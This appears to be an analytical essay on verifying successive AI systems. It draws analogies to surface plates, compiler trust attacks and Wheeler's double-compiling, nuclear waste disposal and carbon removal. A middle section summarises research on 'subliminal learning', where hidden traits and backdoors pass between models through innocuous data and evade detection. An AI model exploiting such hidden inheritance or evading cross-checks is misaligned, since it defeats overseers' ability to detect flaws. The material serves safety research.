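Flatness is entirely a matter of shape, and shape determines how surfaces fit together. A worker could therefore recognise a flat plate without already having one as a reference, and could use a third plate to find faults that would not show up when two matching plates were compared. The plates did not adapt to the test as bacteria adapt to a drug, so a fit was as good evidence after a hundred comparisons as after the first.

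A failed plate also did little harm, because the worker could scrape it again and no factory had yet relied on it. An 1877 book, quoted in the Royal Society's *Scraping a surface plate*, describes the scraper removing metal as "minute shavings or fine powder". A fault in a finished standard was more serious because it might be reproduced in every copy. Holtzapffel therefore advised reserving one of the three plates for making or correcting others. He also recommended Whitworth's design for the ribs underneath, which rested the plate on the same three points wherever it stood, because a plate on four feet could bend on an uneven bench.

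Two AI systems can agree that a successor is safe and both be wrong, just as two plates can match without being flat. A third system does not settle the matter as a third plate would. Plates fit when their errors are opposite, and three errors cannot all be opposite to one another unless they are zero. AI systems agree when their errors are the same, so the equations become A − B = 0, B − C = 0 and A − C = 0, which hold for any error that all three share. Systems with similar training could easily share one, just as three plates can share a twist. The equivalent of a third plate would be a test that systems with a shared error would fail, such as an experiment whose result does not depend on their judgement, or possibly a check by a separately built system, as programmers use a second compiler to check the first. Separate construction may not be enough, since Maudslay and Barton used different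 methods and still needed Troughton's microscopes. Researchers could also imitate the quarter turn by asking a system the same question in a form where a shared error should produce a contradiction. But a machinist can work out from geometry which turns will expose which errors, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a system's values can be wrong. Three plates that fit in every pair and every position must be flat, but agreement on every question among any number of AI systems would not prove that they value what people value.

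## Compilers that build themselves: how hidden flaws are inherited and found

Programmers use each compiler to build the next, much as Maudslay used each lead screw to cut a better one. Like an error in a screw, a flaw in a compiler can pass to its successors, even if it doesn't appear in anything people normally read. Programmers have developed good remedies, so compilers are a useful test of how much we can learn from a tool about its successor.

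### How a compiler builds its successor

People write programs as text, called source code, in languages such as C. A processor cannot run source code, so a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of numerical instructions. Programmers can review source code line by line, but a large executable is practically unreadable.

A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often write a C compiler in C. To build version 2, they compile its source code with the version 1 executable. Version 1 came from an earlier compiler in the same way, and the chain goes back to one that somebody wrote in another language or directly in machine instructions.

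Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that an executable can contain information that is no longer in its source code. He gave a harmless example. C programmers write invisible characters as short codes, such as "\n" for a new line. Suppose someone wants to add "\v" to a C compiler for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler rejects "\v", so the programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new compiler accepts "\v", so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source code with "\v". The source code then no longer contains the number, but later compilers still get it right because each one inherits it from the executable that compiled it.

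A flaw can pass from compiler to compiler in the same way. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however closely, would not protect people from untrusted programs, and he expected flaws at lower levels, such as inside the processor, to be even harder to find.

Many developers routinely test a compiler by running it on its own source code and checking that it reproduces itself exactly. This catches ordinary mistakes, but it misses a flaw that passes from each compiler to the next, because the new copy has the same flaw and the two still match.

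### Checking a compiler with an unrelated one

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a better test in a few sentences online in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in full. Let A be the executable under test, s its source code, and T a second, unrelated compiler. Write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, A's makers used s both for A and for the compiler that built it. The test then has three steps:

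1. Compile s with T to get B = c(s, T).
2. Compile s with B to get C = c(s, B).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will not match A, because different compilers turn the same source code into different machine instructions. Wheeler uses a short program that prints the result of 2 + 2 to explain why this does not matter. Two compilers turn it into two different executables, but both print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is an executable. If A is sound, A and B are two translations of the same source code, so they must produce the same output from the same input. A produces A again when it compiles s, so B must also produce A when it compiles s.

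The outcome depends on whether each compiler has a hidden flaw:

| Compiler A | Compiler T | Comparison of C with A |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Identical |
| Flawed | Sound | Different |
| Sound | Flawed in a way that affects this test | Different |
| Flawed | Has the same inherited flaw | Identical, so the flaw stays hidden |

Wheeler proved two main results with an automatic theorem prover. If C and A are identical, then A corresponds exactly to its source code. And if A's makers built it as they claimed, C and A will be identical. Both results assume, above all, that T contains nothing hidden that affects this test. They also assume that T interprets the programming language as s requires. The second result further assumes that the compiler s describes is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is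 false, but not which one.

The assumption about T still holds if T is slow, produces poor code or is even malicious in ways that do not affect this result. The tester can choose T after an attacker has finished, write a new one, or repeat the test with several compilers, all of which an attacker would have to corrupt.

A match does not show that the source code is harmless, so people still have to read it. Programmers do this routinely, but reading the executable instead would be close to hopeless.

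Two compilers could also share a mistake by accident. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler accepts that two compilers could mistranslate s in the same way, but considers this rare in mature compilers, which developers test heavily. He also argues that accidental matches hardly matter for sabotage, because a compiler that secretly alters other programs must be cleverly designed, and two teams would not produce the same one by chance. That argument is weaker for AI systems, whose shared faults are more likely to arise accidentally from similar training than by design.

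### What the test found

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, and the executables did not match. After much effort he traced the differences to two accidental defects. The compiler mishandled some conversions between short and long numbers, and it stored certain 10-byte values in 12-byte spaces without filling the last two bytes. Once he changed the source code to avoid both problems, the executables matched.

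He then tested two small compilers for the language Lisp, one sound and one that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves, so both would have passed the ordinary test. Only the sound one passed double-compiling, and the differences in the other showed where the hidden code was.

The largest test used GCC, the standard compiler on Linux systems, with Intel's compiler as T. The results matched bit for bit, but only after Wheeler made both builds use the same folder name, which GCC copied into the executable. He also discovered that GCC's build process reused a library from an earlier stage, although its documentation described a complete rebuild. Apart from the Lisp compiler corrupted on purpose, every mismatch he found had a harmless cause. Someone who gets used to harmless mismatches, or has a product to release, might explain away one caused by tampering.

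### Rebuilding a system from 357 bytes

Programmers can also avoid inheriting an unreadable executable. Projects for "bootstrappable builds" try to rebuild a whole system from a starting program, or seed, small enough for a person to inspect. The most complete example comes from Guix, which distributes free software with instructions for building it. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced a chain of builds from a 357-byte program to more than 22,000 software packages. Guix's earlier seed was about 250 megabytes of executables, which Guix described as "practically non-auditable".

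The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Its source code is a list of such pairs with comments explaining them. The pair 58, for example, becomes a byte that tells the processor to fetch a value. Guix counts the executable as source code because a person can match each byte to its pair of digits without trusting a compiler.

Hex0 builds a slightly more convenient tool called hex1, and several further steps lead to M2-Planet, a simple compiler. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a small C compiler. Mes builds a version of tcc, which makes it possible to build an old version of GCC and then newer ones. As in the handover to AI, each tool only has to be good enough to build the next, but here people can read the source code of every tool in the chain.

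Some unreadable parts remained when Guix announced the chain. The first builds needed a 25-megabyte executable to run them, and the chain did not include the Linux kernel underneath. New software also keeps breaking the chain. Since 2013, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a more complicated language than C, so the chain has to pass through older versions that do not. Guix's developers complain that much of this was routine in the early 1990s and that programmers have since forgotten how to do it.

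The two remedies also work together. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that developers built Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical executables. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, because all three checks used GCC and many of the same supporting programs. Several checkers may give little more assurance than one if they have a common ancestor. The developers later added tcc, which is more distantly related.

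### Traits that pass between AI models in unrelated data

AI models can also inherit traits that are not visible to people reading their training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a student can pick up the teacher's traits even from outputs unrelated to those traits. They named this subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

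Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as the wolf, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, so anyone inspecting the training data would have found only numbers. A fresh copy of Qwen, the student, was then trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction about wolves. The researchers asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each, under Qwen's standard instructions. Up to 50.4% of the answers mentioned wolves, depending on the training settings, compared with 8.9% before training. The share reached 97.9% when the instructions in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT instead.

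A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which the same process passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

Shared ancestry helps to explain the effect. Suppose a small change d in the base model's weights, the values that training adjusts, gives the teacher its trait. Let the matrix J describe how the model's answers about numbers respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's answers then differ from the base model's by about Jd. A student with the same starting weights that takes a small training step towards those answers changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The component of this change along d is proportional to dᵀJᵀJd, or |Jd|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least slightly towards the teacher, unless the trait has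 no effect on the answers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version, and in their experiments the trait rarely passed between unrelated models.

Later work shows that the effect is weaker, but can still occur, when teacher and student have separate origins. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from the Pythia family of small models. They counted a student as affected only if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did.

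| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the result in the last row is far above chance, but the typical increase is tiny. The trait can pass to the student partly because the teacher uses some numbers more often than others. In Pythia models, random sequences that matched the teacher's number frequencies kept 40–92% of the effect.

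Using a student and teacher that come from different models offers less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train small models from large ones. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage in passing on the trait. The trait is less hidden here because the probabilities include those for the animal's name. Removing the names greatly reduced the transfer.

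Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact of low-rank training, which uses less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared in their tests when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues still found it in Pythia. It does depend heavily on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example.

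This fragility can make an inherited trait harder to find. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They trained each generation from a fresh copy of Qwen, using only numbers that the previous generation had written. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standard instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but a probe of its internal activity still detected the trait on all 20 questions. The results come from three selected chains of models, two of them chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the rates may not be typical.

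The probe worked because Vo and colleagues had the original teachers and knew what to look for. A developer looking for an unknown trait would have neither advantage. The student may not show the teacher's trait at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes took on a related preference more strongly than the original one, and some students in the wolf experiments named the wolverine as their favourite animal.

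Two papers offer promising leads. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the student's internal activity, and removing that direction eliminated nearly all the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies inherited traits from changes in a student's weights, without access to the training data. Both approaches compare a student with its base model, so they would not reveal a fault that the base model already had.

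### Separate descent without source code

Wheeler's main lesson for AI is to check a model with one that was developed separately. A checker built from the same base model is like a second copy of the same compiler. A checker with different starting weights and training data is a better choice, although developers would need to measure how much the two models still have in common.

The comparison does not carry over, because a neural network has no source code that specifies what it should do. Its developer has a recipe consisting of training programs, data and starting weights. With enough control over random variation, repeating the recipe might reproduce the model exactly, but a match would confirm only that the recipe had produced the model, and nobody could learn what the model values by reading the recipe. Changing the starting weights, as Wheeler changed the compiler, would produce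 a different model even if neither model had a hidden flaw, so a mismatch would not be evidence of one.

The nearest equivalent to Guix's approach would be to train each generation from new starting weights, on data that no earlier model had written or selected. This would prevent models from inheriting flaws through training data, but it would also give up much of the help that Agent N was supposed to provide in building Agent N+1.

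## Nuclear waste: building first and solving disposal later

Vaccinators, machinists and programmers had something that worked, at least roughly, before other people depended on it. But electricity companies began running nuclear reactors in the 1950s without a permanent place for the waste, because they and their governments expected engineers to provide one in time. About seventy years later, no country has buried spent fuel from its power reactors in a permanent repository, although Finland is about to start.

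Uranium fuel is "spent" after four to six years in a reactor. It is hot, and radioactive enough to kill someone standing next to it within minutes. Operators keep it in deep pools of water for at least five years and can then move it to dry casks of concrete and steel. The fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, far longer than any pool or cask will last. Experts have long favoured a geological repository, a network of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock, which should isolate the fuel even if people forget it is there.

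### Weinberg's bargain

In 1966 Weinberg recommended technology as a way around the need for social change, but five years later he took a different view of his own field. In a lecture that *Science* published in 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", he said that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". Breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, would give society almost unlimited energy. In return, society would have to maintain institutions more watchful and longer-lived than any it was used to. The closest existing example he gave was the military "priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons against accidental use.

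Weinberg thought the bargain was worth making. In *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel to the lecture, he still said it required constant vigilance by institutions that must last forever. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, he used *Nuclear energy* to list six features of an acceptable nuclear future. Only one was technical improvement, and the others included tighter security, more isolated sites and a more professional workforce.

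A good repository would need few guards, because the waste would be buried deep in rock. Weinberg's laboratory had tested the idea in a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, and in 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission chose that mine for the first US repository. The commission dropped the plan within two years, after Kansas geologists warned that old oil and gas wells nearby could let water in.

### The "waste confidence" findings

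In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, turned down a petition to stop issuing licences until somebody had shown that disposal would be safe. But it did say, according to Courthouse News, that it would not keep licensing reactors without reasonable confidence that the waste could eventually be disposed of safely. The Commission itself judged whether this condition was met.

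Two years later a federal appeals court in Washington told the Commission to examine the grounds for its confidence. The case, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2008) recounts, concerned two power stations, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island, whose licences would run out between 2007 and 2009. The court wanted to know whether the fuel would have somewhere to go by then and, if not, whether it could safely stay where it was. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered with five findings, each of which it held with "reasonable assurance":

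1. Safe disposal in a mined repository is technically feasible.
2. At least one repository will be available by 2007–2009.
3. Operators will manage the waste safely until then.
4. Fuel can stay safely in storage for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expires.
5. Safe extra storage will be available if operators need it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission understood the engineering behind its first finding well, but the second finding depended on Congress, state governments and the courts, which it did not control. The dates in the second finding matched those in the court's question, so the Commission may have worked backwards from the answer it needed. But a 1982 law had required the Department of Energy to start taking fuel in 1998, so the 2007–2009 dates allowed for about ten years of delay. The Commission acknowledged that the decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction"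 and promised to review it at least every five years.

In its first review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in 1989 the first quarter of the twenty-first century as a "more realistic" date for a repository, and it adopted that forecast in 1990. The latest expected date had moved back 16 years in six years. A 1999 review left the forecast unchanged. By 2010 the commission had decided that the politics of choosing a site made any date premature, so it promised a repository "when necessary" and doubled the period of safe storage.

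| Decision | When a repository would be available | Safe storage after a licence expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | at least 30 years |
| 1990 | by 2025 | at least 30 years |
| 2010 | "when necessary" | at least 60 years |
| 2014 | no prediction | indefinitely, if institutions last |

A forecast without a date cannot be late. The change mattered because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission built its general conclusions about storage into the environmental review for each new licence and renewal, as its *Waste Confidence* explains. Opponents of a particular reactor could not reopen the question when its owner applied for a licence.

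Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision, and the appeals court struck it down in June 2012. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that an agency must consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It may ignore the consequences only if the chance of harm is "remote and speculative", and reasonable assurance of success doesn't establish that. If the Commission had been 90% sure of a repository, for example, it would still have left out a 10% chance that the fuel would stay at the power stations for good.

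The Commission replied that it had already published a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, from mining to disposal. But the table was based on the assumption that a repository would be built, so it could not show what would happen without one. Sentelle concluded that the Commission "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". The court also found that the Commission had not properly examined future leaks from storage pools or the consequences of pool fires.

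In August 2012 the Commission suspended final decisions on new reactors and licence renewals that relied on the findings, according to the National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulator Announces Temporary Suspension of Licensing Decisions* (2012). The suspension lasted about two years. The Commission had reviewed its own forecast for decades without stopping a licence because of it, and suspended licensing decisions only after an outside body examined the reasoning.

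The replacement rule, which the Commission adopted in 2014, analyses what would happen if fuel stayed on the surface for 60 years after a reactor closed, for another century, or indefinitely. It makes no finding about when a repository will open. According to Midpage, a legal database, the analysis assumes that operators will empty the pools within 60 years and replace the dry casks every 100 years, and that institutions will keep control of the fuel forever. Challengers called these assumptions speculative. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2016), upheld the rule but noted that the country still "lacks a permanent solution".

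The 2014 version is better reasoned because it covers the possibility of failure, which the earlier findings left out. Yet keeping fuel on the surface for 10,000 years would mean replacing every cask about a hundred times, with people there to do it each time. Weinberg had warned society about exactly this obligation, and the Commission now assumes that society will meet it.

### Yucca Mountain and the missed deadline

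The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of the waste. The Department of Energy was to choose two sites by a scientific process. Electricity companies would pay a fee on their nuclear power into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and in return the Department promised to start taking their spent fuel by January 31, 1998.

In 1987 Congress told the Department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the state fought the project for the next two decades. The 1998 deadline passed with nowhere to put the fuel. The Department applied for a licence in 2008, then moved to withdraw the application in March 2010 (Power Magazine, *The U.S. Spent Nuclear Fuel Policy*), ending some twenty years of work. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows, but it has had no development money for more than 15 years (Zaremba, 2026, *The U.S. Has $50 Billion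 for Nuclear Waste*).

Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026) reproduces a congressional committee's figures from September, which put spent fuel at more than 99,000 tons, growing by about 2,000 tons a year. It is stored at 75 sites in 33 states, and about a quarter of the sites no longer have a working reactor. Other recent counts are slightly lower, at 95,000 to 97,000 metric tons, but all exceed the 70,000 tons that the law allows at Yucca Mountain, as Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) points out. Even a finished Yucca Mountain could not legally hold all the waste, and at 2,000 tons a year, the stock must have passed the limit more than a decade ago.

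The companies sued over the missed deadline and mostly won. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) puts the damages paid by September 30, 2025 at $12.2 billion and those still to come at $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. The total of $50.8 billion to $56.5 billion is close to the $51.4 billion that the Nuclear Waste Fund then held. Taxpayers, not the fund, pay the damages. In the 2025 financial year the government paid $1.1 billion in damages, while Congress appropriated $12 million from the fund for waste disposal and $55 million for a programme that includes interim storage.

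The estimate of future damages also assumes an opening date for a federal interim store that does not exist. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* gives that date as 2046, if the government builds the store. The Department of Energy notes that the estimate depends on Congress continuing to provide money and changing the law to allow such a store.

### Sweden, California and Finland

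Other governments required more than confidence that the waste could be disposed of. Sweden's parliament passed the Stipulation Act in 1977, when the country already had several reactors running and more under construction. The act required the owner of a new reactor to show, before loading fuel, how and where the waste could go with complete safety. The owner could present either a plan for disposing of the spent fuel directly or a contract for reprocessing, which separates reusable material from the waste, along with a plan for disposing of what was left.

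The reactor owners set up a joint project and produced their first plan within a year. In 1978 the government judged the geological evidence insufficient and asked for more drilling, which kept finished reactors idle. A new government accepted the results in 1979, although most of the geologists the regulator consulted were unconvinced. By 1983 the project had developed KBS-3, a design that seals the fuel in copper canisters surrounded by clay, about 500 metres down in granite. Sweden replaced the act in 1984 and eventually ran twelve reactors.

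The condition therefore quickly produced a credible design, but it required only a plan, not a repository. Sweden did not start building one until January 2025, at Forsmark, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

California's condition was harder to satisfy. Under a 1976 law, the state could not approve a new nuclear plant until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of the waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting California's argument that reactors with nowhere to send their waste were a poor economic risk. Plants already under construction went ahead, including Diablo Canyon, but no others followed. In 2026 the United States still has no repository for spent fuel, and California's condition has not been met. The law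 limited how much more waste the state would produce, but it did not speed up disposal, because neither California nor its electricity companies had the power to build a repository.

Finland had no equivalent of the Swedish act when it started its first four reactors. In 1983 its government set a timetable that required the reactor owners to choose a site by 2000 and begin disposal around 2020. The owners also had to pay for it. A ban on exporting waste in the 1990s stopped one of the two companies from sending its spent fuel to Russia. The companies set up a joint firm, Posiva, which chose Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. The municipality could have vetoed the project but voted for it in 2000, and parliament approved it the next year.

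eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, the government granted Posiva a licence to operate the Onkalo repository, 22 years after construction began. Onkalo uses the Swedish design, with tunnels 400 to 450 metres down. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) gives its capacity as 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva will place at most 60 canisters a year and expects to finish in the 2120s. Joule Post expects the first burials in early 2027, but Posiva has not committed to a date.

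Finland's nuclear safety regulator, STUK, also moved slowly. The ministry asked for its opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages, and STUK gave its approval only in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026), the regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. STUK must still inspect Onkalo before Posiva can bury anything, and Posiva must submit a new safety assessment within ten years. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) notes that the reactor owners remain financially responsible. The state takes over responsibility for the fuel only after the tunnels are full and closed.

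### What got the repositories built

A binding condition was neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Finland got furthest without a rule like Sweden's, and California made no progress with a stricter one. But the Finnish case is weaker evidence, because Finland used a design that Swedish companies had developed to satisfy their condition. Finland also set deadlines for the companies that owned the reactors and could do the work.

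Finland and Sweden both have very old, stable bedrock, but the United States has suitable rock too, so geology alone does not explain their different results. Since 1999 the United States has buried military waste contaminated with plutonium in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico. A drum burst there in 2014 and stopped the work for nearly three years. The Carlsbad site opened and Yucca Mountain did not, partly because Carlsbad's leaders had sought the project for its jobs, while Nevada never agreed to take the waste.

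Sweden's experience also suggests that local consent matters. In the 1990s two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted against hosting a repository, and the waste company left. It then found two willing municipalities, both of which already had reactors, and chose the one with the better rock. Consent is probably easier to get near a nuclear plant, where people may be more comfortable with the industry or depend on it for work.

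There are too few countries to separate these causes with confidence. The order of events suggests that conditions and deadlines got the technical work done, and that local consent determined where a repository could go. Posiva's chief executive credited a stable society and predictable conditions as well as expertise, which is close to what Weinberg had in mind.

Conditions can also backfire. *Obama Administration*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that linking reactor licences to disposal let opponents of nuclear power stop new reactors by stopping Yucca Mountain. The link did give them a reason to oppose the site, although the article itself says it hardly mattered for 30 years, when no company wanted to build a reactor. Nevada's residents also had their own reasons to object. A condition works best when the people who have to meet it want the activity to go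 ahead and nobody else can easily prevent them from meeting it.

### The case for waiting

Delaying disposal has done little measured harm so far. Dry casks cool the fuel without fans or pumps, so a power cut or a distracted operator does not matter much. The congressional committee said the US stock was stored safely. The Commission found in 2010 that past leaks from pools had a negligible effect on health. The court faulted it for not properly assessing future leaks, but nobody has shown that the past ones injured the public.

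Delay can also improve the solution. Spent fuel loses most of its heat and radioactivity in its first few decades out of the reactor, which makes it easier to handle and lets engineers pack it more closely underground. If the Atomic Energy Commission had hurried at Lyons, it would have put waste in a mine surrounded by old boreholes, where retrieving it might have been difficult and dangerous. The extra years that STUK took over Onkalo are a small delay compared with the 100,000 years that a mistake could last.

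These arguments support storing fuel carefully while somebody works on a repository, but they are a weaker defence of American policy, under which hardly anyone is doing that work. The safety record covers only a few decades in a rich and fairly stable country, so it is little evidence of how safe pools or casks would be if nobody guarded them. Waiting has also shifted much of the burden to taxpayers, who pay the damages, and to towns whose reactors closed long ago, which still have the fuel and never agreed to keep it.

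Spent fuel stays where people put it, so there is usually time to fix a storage error. A deployed AI system acts, and if it is misaligned, the damage may spread while its developer waits for a better alignment method. A model that nobody is running is more like stored fuel, so waiting is much safer before deployment than after it. The timing of Sweden's condition is therefore the feature most worth copying. Reactor owners had to present their plan before they loaded the fuel, when the reactor had not yet produced any waste, and the government could tell them to do more drilling. The equivalent rule for AI would require a developer, before putting Agent N+1 to work, to show an outside judge how people will check its research.

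## Carbon removal: counting a future technology in today's plans

American regulators licensed reactors for decades because they expected a waste repository that nobody had built. Climate planners make a similar assumption about carbon dioxide removal, taking the gas out of the air and storing it. People already do this on a large scale by growing forests. But in many plans for limiting global warming, planners also rely on newer methods that hardly anyone uses yet, and they include this future removal when they calculate how much coal, oil and gas the world can still burn.

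### How removal entered the models

Warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total people have emitted, and much less on when they emitted it. Scientists can therefore turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total that people can still emit. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) puts the budget for a 66% chance of staying below 2°C at no more than 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015 onwards, or about 30 years of emissions at the time. Removing a tonne later makes room for another tonne now, so a world that was sure of removing 500 billion tonnes could emit 1,700 billion and stay within the budget.

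Researchers look for ways to meet such limits using integrated assessment models, computer programs that represent the economy, energy, land use and the climate together. They enter a temperature limit and the expected cost of each technology, and the program searches for the cheapest way to stay within the limit over the century. In the scenarios that Fuss and colleagues studied, carbon was usually removed by burning plants for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide and pumping it underground. The plants took that carbon from the air as they grew, so burying it should reduce the amount in the air. The energy produced offsets part of the cost.

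The cheapest plan depends on how much modellers discount future costs. They usually apply some discount, partly because they expect people to be richer later. Suppose removing a tonne will cost $200 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that counts as $17 today (200 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰), so the cheapest plan postpones any cut in emissions that costs more than $17 a tonne now. At 1% a year, the same removal counts as $122, so many more cuts are worth making now.

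The climate researchers Anderson and Peters (2016) point out that these models also often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies. In the example, the $200 removal is certain to be available. A planner who gave it only an even chance of working would have to account for the damage if it failed, and might choose a very different plan.

Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of 116 modelled scenarios consistent with staying below 2°C required global emissions to be negative at some point after 2050, meaning that people would remove more carbon dioxide than they emitted. In some scenarios, bioenergy with carbon capture removed 1,000 billion tonnes or more by 2100, which nearly doubled the carbon budget. Scenarios that excluded removal were all substantially more expensive.

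The 2015 Paris Agreement made carbon removal harder to avoid by adding the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction* reports Anderson's estimate that meeting this aim without removal would require the world economy to stop emitting carbon within a decade.

### A gamble or a set of options

Anderson and Peters called carbon-removal technologies an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". Bioenergy with carbon capture had one large demonstration plant in 2016, yet many scenarios assumed a large-scale rollout beginning as early as 2030. Growing the bioenergy crops would typically take one to two times the area of India. Modellers also tended to report net emissions, which hid how much removal they had assumed.

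Anderson and Peters mainly argued that if removal works as well as the models assume, relying on it would lead to a small, temporary overshoot of the temperature limit, but if it fails after governments have postponed their cuts, the world could be heading for something like 4°C of warming. The harm would fall hardest on poor communities that had emitted little. They thought governments should plan their cuts as if removal would never work at scale and treat any that did work as a bonus, though they did not want to abandon research on removal, or even its use.

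Other researchers replied in *Science* that calling removal a gamble would sideline options that might help. According to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign website, they argued that throwing someone a life preserver is better than not throwing one, even if the rescue may fail. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal is like letting someone jump into a torrent because an undeveloped technology might save them. Each analogy is partly right, since the first fits the carbon dioxide already in the air and the second fits the emissions that governments have yet to allow.

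Modellers also object to the word "bet". Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, say that scenarios show what follows from various assumptions about population, costs and technology, and are not predictions. (CDR stands for carbon dioxide removal.) A scenario doesn't commit anyone to act, but it becomes a bet when a government adopts its emissions without arranging the removal it assumes. Most governments have yet to say clearly how much they plan to remove, when or by what method. By contrast, Sweden required nuclear reactor owners to present a waste disposal plan before they loaded their fuel.

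Some evidence suggests that people treat the models' results as requirements. In *How carbon dioxide removal lost its way*, Neumann (2026) traced through some 50 sources the common claim that the world must durably remove about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050. The figure came from sets of scenarios in which the amount of removal varied with the ambition of early emissions cuts, not with the temperature target. Scenarios with looser targets had higher emissions, not less removal. The 10 billion tonnes therefore partly reflected a choice about how fast to cut emissions.

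The best argument for removal is that the world will need some of it in any case. Farming, aviation, shipping and heavy industry will probably keep producing emissions that are very hard to eliminate. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) concludes that temperatures will keep rising unless removal balances any emissions that continue. But in its cost-effective scenarios, emissions cuts contribute at least 80% of what is needed to reach that balance.

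That is a good reason to develop removal, but it doesn't justify the extra removal that delay makes necessary. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares scenarios in which countries make the deepest possible emissions cuts immediately with scenarios in which they start ten years later. The delay raises total removal between 2023 and 2100 from 841 billion to 1,005 billion tonnes. Newer methods account for all the increase, because forests are limited by the available land. Even with the extra removal, temperatures peak about 0.15°C higher and stay above 1.5°C for 68 years instead of 55.

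### Assumed and actual removal

People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 5% of what they emit. New and replanted forests do about 99.9% of this. Newer methods removed only 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, according to *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026). Most of that came from biochar, a charcoal made from plant material that decays slowly in soil, and half a million tonnes from bioenergy with carbon capture. Direct air capture, which uses machines to extract carbon dioxide from ordinary air, removed about 1,500 tonnes.

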